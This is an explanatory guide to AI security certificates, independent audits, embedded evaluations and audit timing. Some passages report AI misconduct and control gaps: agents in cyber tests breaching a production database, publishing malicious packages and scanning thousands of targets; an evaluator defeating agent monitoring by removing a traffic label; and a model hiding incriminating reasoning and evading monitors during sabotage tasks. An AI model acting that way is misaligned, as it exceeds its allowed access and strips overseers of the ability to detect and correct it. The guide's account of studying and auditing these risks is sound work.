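Certificates are far more common than statements about RAND levels, and they are based on independent examinations. They cover the supplier's ordinary security work, such as controlling who can log in, approving changes and responding to incidents.

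| | What the examiner looks at | Period | Examiner | Where to find the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the controls are suitably designed | One date | An independent accounting firm | The system description |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls also worked in practice | Usually 3 to 12 months | An independent accounting firm | The system description and the list of exceptions |
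| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | The scope statement and the Statement of Applicability |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages its development or use of AI | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | The scope statement and the Statement of Applicability |
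| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets US government security requirements | Continuous monitoring, with a yearly assessment | An accredited assessor, whose findings the government uses to authorise the service | The authorisation boundary and the list of open weaknesses |

A SOC 2 report is the most informative of these for a buyer who reads beyond the first page. It must cover security, but the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy, so an entirely favourable report may not cover privacy. The system description names the products that the accountant examined. If it lists only the developer's own API and the buyer gets the model through Google Cloud, the report doesn't cover the servers the buyer will use.

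Suppliers can also "carve out" companies they depend on, such as a cloud host. The accountant then doesn't test the host's controls, so the customer needs the host's report too. The supplier's report also lists controls that the customer must run itself, such as removing former employees' accounts. A customer that doesn't read this list may be missing a large part of the protection.

Exceptions are cases where the accountant found that a control had failed. A report can contain several and still have a favourable overall opinion. For example, two of 25 former employees might have kept their access for a month after leaving. That would be serious if they could read customer prompts, but much less so if they could only book meeting rooms.

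A list with no exceptions is weaker evidence than it looks because, like a clean attack test, it is based on a sample. If the accountant checks 25 departures and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

An ISO 27001 certificate is often a single page, so most of the useful information is elsewhere. A scope statement such as "customer support operations, Dublin" would give the buyer no information about the servers that run the model. The Statement of Applicability shows which of the standard's 93 reference controls the company applies and why it leaves out the rest. The certificate doesn't list the faults that auditors found, so the buyer has to ask for them.

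ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires a company to assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people, assign responsibility, and follow its own plans. The auditor doesn't decide whether a particular model is safe.

FedRAMP is the most demanding of the group, at least at its upper levels. The US government sets the list of controls, so the supplier can't choose an easier list. On the traditional route, an assessor also runs a penetration test, and the supplier regularly reports its open weaknesses to the government. A newer route, in development since 2025, relies more on automated evidence. The authorisation covers only the systems inside a defined boundary, often a separate government version of the service. Commercial customers of the ordinary version may get none of the controls the assessor tested.

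### Why certificates don't measure resistance to attacks on the model

None of these schemes requires the examiner to measure how often hidden instructions or jailbreaks succeed, or sets a maximum success rate. A supplier can list "we red-team each model before release" as one of its SOC 2 controls. The accountant would look for evidence that the red-teaming took place, such as a dated report and a manager's approval. If the report showed that 40% of attacks had succeeded, the control would still have worked as described.

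ISO 42001 comes closer to covering prompt injection, because a company that deploys agents should identify it as a risk, but the company decides how much of that risk to accept. A FedRAMP penetration tester might try a few hostile prompts on a chat window within the authorization boundary, but this would not give a buyer an attack success rate to compare with another supplier's.

The accounting profession seems to recognise the gap. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which publishes the criteria for SOC 2, has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a separate certification for AI systems and agents. The partners, who are selling the certification, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Still, the AICPA would have had little reason to create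 it if SOC 2 already covered the risk.

### Supply-chain evidence

A model service depends on a lot of software from other companies, and an attacker may find one of those companies easier to break into than the model's developer. Suppliers can offer several kinds of evidence about the outside software they use.

A signed model lets a recipient detect tampering. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of every model file and signs the list of fingerprints with a private key. The recipient computes the fingerprints again and checks them against the list. Changing even a single weight changes the fingerprint. The signature can't reveal a fault that was already there when the publisher signed, so a model trained on poisoned data would pass. Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so they can only ask whether the cloud host checks the signature each time it loads the model.

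A software bill of materials lists the components in a product with their versions, and newer formats can also list models and datasets. It is mainly useful after someone finds malware in a widely used package. With an up-to-date list, a company can check within minutes whether it runs the affected version, which could otherwise take days. The list doesn't show whether each component is secure.

NIST SP 800-218A, published in 2024, is the main US reference for secure development practice. It extends NIST's general guide to secure software development with AI-specific practices, such as checking training data for signs of poisoning and protecting weights from unauthorised access. NIST doesn't certify anyone against this guidance. A supplier that claims to follow it should be able to support the claim, which is weak evidence on its own, with a table that matches each practice to a document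 or record.

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out where outside researchers can report a flaw, what they may test and how quickly the supplier will reply. If a supplier also runs a bug bounty, buyers need to check what it pays for, because these programmes vary. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a bug bounty among its defences against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, which is a different purpose from finding security flaws in the servers that hold customer files. The time a supplier takes to fix reported flaws is more useful than the number of bounties it has paid, since a high number may mean either poor software or many capable people looking.

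### Certificates and the incidents of 2025 and 2026

LiteLLM makes a popular gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to many models. Gateways are attractive targets because they usually hold the access keys for every model behind them. In March 2026, malware got into LiteLLM's open-source project. At the time, LiteLLM described itself on its website as certified to SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, according to TechInformed.

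LiteLLM had used Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for such audits. An anonymous post had already accused Delve of issuing fake SOC 2 reports. Delve denied this, saying that it conducts no audits and that independent licensed auditors issue every final report. It then offered its customers free repeat audits. According to a TechCrunch headline of 30 March, listed by Toolradar, LiteLLM dropped Delve. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify through a competitor of Delve and was looking for independent auditors to verify its compliance.

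None of this proves the original reports were false. Even a careful SOC 2 examination could have missed the weakness that let the malware in, because accountants sample controls and don't inspect every software release. But a buyer who filed the certificates without looking up the auditor would have had no idea how much work the auditor had done. Checking an accounting firm's licence or a certification body's accreditation takes a few minutes.

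Mercor, a start-up that supplies training work to AI developers, said it had suffered a cyberattack tied to the LiteLLM compromise, according to another headline on Toolradar's list. Information stolen from Mercor by hackers then turned up in the year's best-known access failure.

Bloomberg reported in April that a few members of a private Discord chat had used Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with the leaked Mercor information about Anthropic's past practices, and guessed where the model was. If the leaked information came from the LiteLLM attack, which the dates allow but Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't establish, malware in a certified gateway helped the group find a highly restricted model.

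Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report that a group had gained unauthorised access to its restricted Mythos model through a third-party vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group reportedly used the running model without obtaining its weights, and had not used it for cyberattacks. The security executive David Lindner told Fortune that China must already have broken in too, but he was guessing from how easily the group got in.

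Access should require more than an address that outsiders can guess, and a company should notice strangers using its most sensitive product. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. A certificate might have covered both controls, but the weakness was in a vendor's environment, which a developer's SOC 2 report can easily leave out. The method was already known, since RAND's list of 38 attack routes includes "vendors with access to information".

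In a longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025, so on the usual schedule a follow-up audit would have been due around January 2026, while the classifiers were still off. The certificate may not have covered those platforms, and even if it did, an auditor checking procedures could have missed the gap.

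A third party's environment was also the weak point in the three cybersecurity-test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, notes that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. A buyer could reasonably ask any developer how it monitors its contractors' systems, because the certificates probably won't show this.

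### The case for certificates

Certificates still have some value despite these failures. Much of RAND's list consists of ordinary problems, such as outdated software, exposed passwords, incorrect settings and spare copies of sensitive data. Only eight of the 38 attack routes are likely to be feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. An ISO 27001 or SOC 2 examination makes a company assign someone to the ordinary problems and keep records of the work. A young supplier may have had no routine for removing former employees' access until a large customer demanded a report.

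Certificates also save the buyer work. A developer can't let thousands of customers inspect its servers, but one accountant can examine them once and give every customer the same report. Because SOC 2 reports share a structure, a buyer can compare the exceptions of two email-assistant suppliers in an afternoon. For most small companies, the alternative is a questionnaire that the supplier fills in about itself, which is much weaker evidence.

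RAND studied compliance in other dangerous industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four things that successful schemes need: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. SOC 2 and the ISO standards provide requirements and some verification. Their enforcement is mostly commercial, since a supplier that loses its certificate may lose customers but seldom has to stop operating. RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard provide requirements for protecting model weights, but verification has barely begun. Brundage and colleagues propose including this verification in an audit of the whole developer, with information security as one of four areas of risk.

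## Independent audits: access, independence and levels of assurance

The other three areas are deliberate misuse of a model, unintended model behaviour, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a badly run company can still produce a well-tested model. An audit's value depends mostly on which records the auditor sees and what the developer can keep out of the report.

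### From scope to publication

If a developer claims that its staff can read customers' prompts only after a second person approves, an auditor would need the access logs to check the claim. An auditor hired only to "review data protection" could read the policy, find it sensible and stop there. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance, so they want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can change the pass marks after seeing the results.

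Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research group GovAI, divide the access an auditor needs into systems, staff and documents. The auditor can check each source against the others. The policy sets out the approval rule, the logs show who opened which prompts, and an engineer may mention a shortcut that everyone uses during outages. Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. If a company refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as is established practice in financial auditing.

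Developers have some good reasons to refuse auditors access. Once a developer has shared its board minutes with outsiders, a court may be able to order their disclosure. Staff may also reveal secrets unrelated to the audit. Developers can reduce these risks by lending auditors monitored laptops and forbidding them to take copies away, but a developer that controls the auditor's notes also has some control over the audit.

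The auditor should choose the test methods. In a thorough audit, it repeats some of the developer's own evaluations and checks that the model it is testing is the one on sale. The auditor also has to keep its test questions private, because the developer could train its next model on them. It can include a "canary", a unique meaningless string, in the test. If a later model can reproduce the string, its developer has probably trained on the test. Employees may say less in interviews, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, while an auditor is in the building.

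The company then reads a draft and corrects factual errors. This is fair, because an outsider can easily misread an unfamiliar log, but it also lets the company argue over every unwelcome sentence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Unresolved disputes would go to arbitration.

Redaction is harder to police. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed terms, summarised by Charnock and colleagues, under which the developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover many unfavourable findings, such as one that staff often read prompts without approval, because they would hurt sales. The auditor therefore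 needs the right to state whether the redactions affect its conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

The board and relevant executives should get the full report, and customers will usually see a summary. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attest that any summary the company publishes is fair. They also want each report to list what the auditor left out and why, which a buyer should read first. A bare announcement that an outside group has assessed a model is almost useless to a buyer. Some agreements could even include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings and disclose only that the assessment took place.

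### The four AI Assurance Levels

As the AI Assurance Level rises, the auditor sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it takes on trust | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system through its programming interface, with safeguards on and off; a few documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
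| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some internals of the main systems; safety documents, incident records and samples of training data; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release gate for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any decision, and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed |
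| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus the hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them |

AAL-1 is the weakest level by a wide margin. Brundage and colleagues concede that it wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. It can reveal glaring faults, such as a safeguard that fails basic tests, but the conclusions go out of date quickly and provide little information about the company as a whole.

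AAL-2 would be much more useful to the buyer of an email assistant. An auditor at this level could repeat a sample of the prompt-injection tests and find out whether the developer had left out the bad runs. The auditor could also discover that staff ignore the approval rule for reading prompts, if the sample included that rule. The audit would probably miss a long-running, deliberate cover-up, but most buyers can accept that risk for an assistant that drafts emails. Brundage and colleagues intended AAL-4 for much higher stakes, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

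The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A single company deploying an email assistant could hardly justify these costs, but a developer could spread them over all its customers.

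In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both dates.

The higher levels are hard to reach mainly because the auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. An employee could disable a safeguard with a small change, or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave very little trace. Compute accounting, in which the auditor tracks how the company used its computing power, partly addresses this problem. If the auditor can account for 97% of the capacity, any secret training run has to fit into the remaining 3%. This limits the size of a hidden model but doesn't rule one out, and the accounting is technically difficult.

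A second problem is that the records that would convince a sceptic are often valuable to rivals, so developers keep them secret. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Researchers have also run tests inside sealed hardware that protects both the developer's model and the auditor's questions. So far they have tested only small models that weren't in production, and the methods need to become much more efficient before they can handle a frontier model.

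An audit's conclusion may become false within a day, so AAL-3 and AAL-4 both depend on continuous monitoring. Some of this technology has simpler substitutes, such as carefully vetted auditors who work inside the company, or rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to pilot such methods, although they doubt that all of them could work on a large scale.

### How much an outside evaluator can see

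*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second scale with a confusingly similar name. It has three "access levels" for outsiders who test what a model could do if misused. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for such evaluators but doesn't define it, and the access levels are meant to define it.

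| Access level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
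| AL3, white-box | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Giving evaluators more access mainly reduces the risk that they miss a dangerous ability. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and an evaluator who can read its reasoning or switch off its refusals is more likely to find out. The same access creates risks for the developer. Evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and design from its internal signals, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a real attack.

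The two scales measure different things. A team with white-box access to one model for a fortnight would have AL3 access, but its findings would support only an AAL-1 conclusion because it would know almost nothing about the company. The access levels also don't cover prompt injection or customer data. Outside tests often have the same limitation. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* gives long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking as its examples for GPT-5. A buyer who sees "external testing" in a system card needs to check whether any of it resembles the intended use.

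Even complete access to a finished model can come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a research organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an outsider has to look inside the company to check whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model.

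### What outsiders have examined so far

The broadest exercise to date is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also answered a long questionnaire about capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, independent of model releases.

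According to Charnock and colleagues of GovAI, the companies had no right of approval over the public report itself. But METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell which conclusions rest on more evidence than the report shows.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work in the developer's offices with access similar to that of its employees. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, the monitoring covered only traffic with a certain label, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR wrote that some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

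The next such assessment followed the Hugging Face breach. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. The plan had been for two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits after early drafts of the report revealed gaps. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

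METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was less intensive, and it could hardly have found flaws like those found in March, because such flaws were unlikely to appear in any document.

Most of this work is close to AAL-1 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. It went deeper in places, but it was short and covered only one system, one incident or the companies' own answers.

### OpenAI's pilot and the dispute with Apollo

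In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the internal staff who assess risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with Apollo, METR, the research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

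NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

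Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and it approves the individual evaluators. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

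Two restrictions weaken the public report. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal-only model, it couldn't tell the public, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it because it receives the full report. The pilot may therefore help OpenAI's own oversight more than it helps customers.

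Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a larger assessment, in which six people would spend four months at OpenAI. They would investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence for them. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip but makes interviews less useful, and they are often the best way to learn about unwritten shortcuts.

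Less than three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

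OpenAI's announcement is partly consistent with both readings. It split Apollo's work into two stages, so Chen's word "initial" may refer to the first. But for that stage OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", together with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. One part of one model's training would be a very small selection. However, the announcement's words "selected" and "relevant" leave the choice to OpenAI, and Apollo's announcement mentioned "scoped rules of access".

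Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, agreed with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims. Its researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This seems right if Meinke's description is accurate, because nobody can establish that models have never attempted subversion in internal use by examining part of one training run.

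In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The talks with OpenAI were continuing in early December, so Apollo may still get more access. The dispute shows why the parties should agree on a list of systems and records before anyone announces an audit. It also shows the value of letting evaluators speak about their working conditions, because otherwise customers would have known only that six experts were inside OpenAI for four months.

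### Whether developers act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines what companies did after outsiders found a problem. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, and 179 of the 211 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

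The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). The study documents some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

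The 86% is best read as an upper limit on how often developers did nothing, because a developer that fixes a flaw quietly, or announces the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as having no response. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings from METR's March assessment, and similar private repairs have probably followed other reports. But a private repair doesn't help a buyer who has read about the flaw and needs to know whether it still exists. The buyer can ask the developer what it changed in response to each adverse finding about the model, and who tested the change. The GovAI paper proposes that developers routinely publish which recommendations they accept, with a plan and regular progress updates.

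### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors who work inside a company can see more, but they may also come to adopt its point of view. Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and to the largest American banks, where a federal supervisor has a permanent presence. These examples only partly support Amodei's proposal, because those inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, while an embedded AI evaluator works at the developer's invitation and can lose access if the developer finds it too unwelcome.

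Evaluators may also want a job at the company they are assessing. A cooling-off period, which OpenAI's protocols include, can reduce this temptation. An evaluation group can also rotate its staff or have colleagues outside the company review the findings. These measures are demanding in a field with so few experts, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

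Goodfire is the hardest of OpenAI's four partners to describe as an auditor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but customers should probably treat its work as help for OpenAI's engineers rather than a check on them.

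Payment raises similar problems. Brundage and colleagues insist that an auditor's fee must not depend on its findings, but they don't think this is enough, since an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That threshold would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, each paying the same, would get 20% of its fees from each.

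Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access, as it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Brundage and colleagues would require audits at AAL-3 to be funded by someone other than the company under audit, and they called for progress towards such payment models by the end of 2026.

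The people who argue for more auditing have interests too. Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company helped write Brundage's paper, and all four organisations could gain work or influence if developers followed its advice. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and few other people know the subject as well, but a buyer should be a little cautious about the paper's estimates of how soon the higher levels of assurance will be ready.

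A government auditor wouldn't need the developer's money, and it could have a legal right of access. According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI would benefit from that conclusion, but the shortage of experts is real. Political independence is also a problem. The Commerce Department created the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. In June, the same department forced Fable 5 off the market without publishing its evidence. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show the center its worst test results.

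Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise based on financial auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the US Congress created a non-profit board that inspects the auditors of public companies. A similar board for AI could set standards and take away an auditor's accreditation. To reduce capture, many of its members would come from outside AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove members. No such board exists yet, so buyers must judge an auditor's independence for themselves. They can at least ask who paid for the audit, who chose its staff and who could block publication.

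For now, findings from invited auditors are more convincing when they are unfavourable. OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to want METR to find flaws in their systems, so their invitation hardly affects the credibility of any flaw METR reports. A favourable conclusion needs more support if the developer chose the auditor and controlled its access.

### Internal audit

Many companies have an internal audit department that checks the work of other departments and has some independence from them. Brundage and colleagues don't count internal audits as independent, and don't think they alone can give outsiders credible assurance. Internal auditors work for the company, and customers rarely see their reports.

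Internal auditors are still a useful complement. They know the systems, don't need special permission to see them, and can check the same control every week. In the example of customers' prompts, an internal team could review each month's access logs, and an outside auditor could later examine a sample of those reviews. This works best if the internal team reports to the board rather than to the manager whose product it is checking. The outside auditor should also ask what problems the internal team has found, because a team that has never found any probably hasn't checked thoroughly.

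A deployer can use its internal audit staff in the same way. They can check that the email assistant has only the permissions managers approved and that someone reads its alerts, though they can't inspect the developer.

### When the test does the harm

Testing can harm people who never agreed to it, as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests of Claude models showed. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced outside evaluators, also had an incident, so independence and expertise don't prevent accidents, at least in tests of agents that can act on the internet.

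Embedded assessments carry a milder version of the same risk. An evaluator who attacks a live monitoring system may set off false alarms or interrupt real work. The GovAI paper suggests labelling the evaluator's traffic so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. The label has to stay secret from the agents and attackers the system is supposed to catch, or they could copy it.

Contracts for such tests usually set limits on what people may do. A safe harbour, for example, is a developer's promise not to sue evaluators who act in good faith and stay within agreed limits. An agent can exceed those limits even when every person has kept to them, and the developer's promise can't stop a third party from suing. The contract should therefore also specify who watches the agent during the test, who can stop it, and who notifies any outside organisation whose systems the agent reaches. Brundage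 and colleagues add that legal protection for auditors must not leave a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so a victim with a claim against only the auditor might recover very little.

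## How scheduled audits fit into release decisions

An auditor who starts work in January and reports in June may describe a model that customers can no longer buy. Yearly audits still suit questions about a developer's security staff, approval rules and data centres, which change far more slowly than its models. For questions about a particular model, a buyer needs checks that are timed differently, and needs to know which changes invalidate an old finding.

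### Periodic, triggered and continuous checks

Periodic audits happen on a fixed schedule, usually once a year. They work for governance and infrastructure, such as who may approve a release or how the company controls access to customers' prompts. If an auditor finds in March that a second person must approve all access to those prompts, that rule will probably still exist in October, even if the developer has released three models since.

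A triggered review follows an event such as a release, a change to a safeguard or a serious incident. It is narrower than a yearly audit and has to be faster. For example, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. For a new release, a reviewer could repeat the prompt-injection tests on the version about to go on sale and check that the developer had completed its own release procedure.

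Software runs most continuous checks, and a deployer can run some of them itself. Suppose a company sends its email assistant the same 200 test messages every day. The assistant normally mishandles four of them (2%), and someone investigates whenever it mishandles ten or more in a day. If failures are independent, chance alone will cause about three false alarms a year. If an unannounced change at the supplier triples the failure rate, the check has a 77% chance of raising an alarm on the first day, while a yearly audit might find the problem 11 months late.

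Developers run continuous checks on a much larger scale. OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra while customers use it and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action, but a task that runs through the API stops without that option, so the owner of an email assistant built on the API needs a plan for half-finished work.

The monitoring has weaknesses. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI had mostly told the model to evade monitoring in these tests, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to.

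Scheduled audits and release reviews make each other more useful. An auditor who already knows how a developer runs its tests and where it keeps the records can review a new release in days, while a new auditor might need that long just to request access. This is perhaps the best argument for auditing a company yearly even when its models change every few weeks.

### When a finding lapses

A validity condition specifies when a finding lapses. Suppose a reviewer finds that attackers succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts against one version of a model, with its safeguards on, when it read email through an API. The reviewer could add that the finding lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the weights, a classifier or the fallback model, or if the deployer gives the model a new tool.

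| Finding | Suitable timing | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves all access to customers' prompts | Yearly audit | A reorganisation, a new contractor with access, or a breach |
| The model resists hidden instructions in email | Review at each release | New weights, a changed safeguard or fallback, or a newly published attack that works |
| The developer followed its release procedure for this model | Review at each release | Nothing, but the finding covers no other model |
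| The assistant handles the standard test messages as usual | Daily test | A count outside the normal range |

A new version number is a poor trigger for an audit on its own, because a product can change without one. Routing faults at Anthropic in 2025 changed customers' answers while the weights stayed the same, and Fable 5 returned from withdrawal under its old name with a new classifier. OpenAI launched its dots agents 26 days after Astra on the same model, so a rule that required audits only for new models would have missed them.

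The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first US law to require yearly audits of frontier developers, comes close to setting a validity condition. A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers describe in their own published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each one decides which modifications require a new report. A developer could decide that a new classifier doesn't count, even if the classifier sends far more requests to a weaker fallback model.

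### A year of releases against a single audit

Anthropic's confirmed 2026 release dates show how little a yearly audit can cover. The table uses a hypothetical audit that examined everything up to 30 June and was published on 30 September.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Covered by the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, 145 days after release |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group | Yes, at least two months after release |
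| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, three weeks after release |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No |

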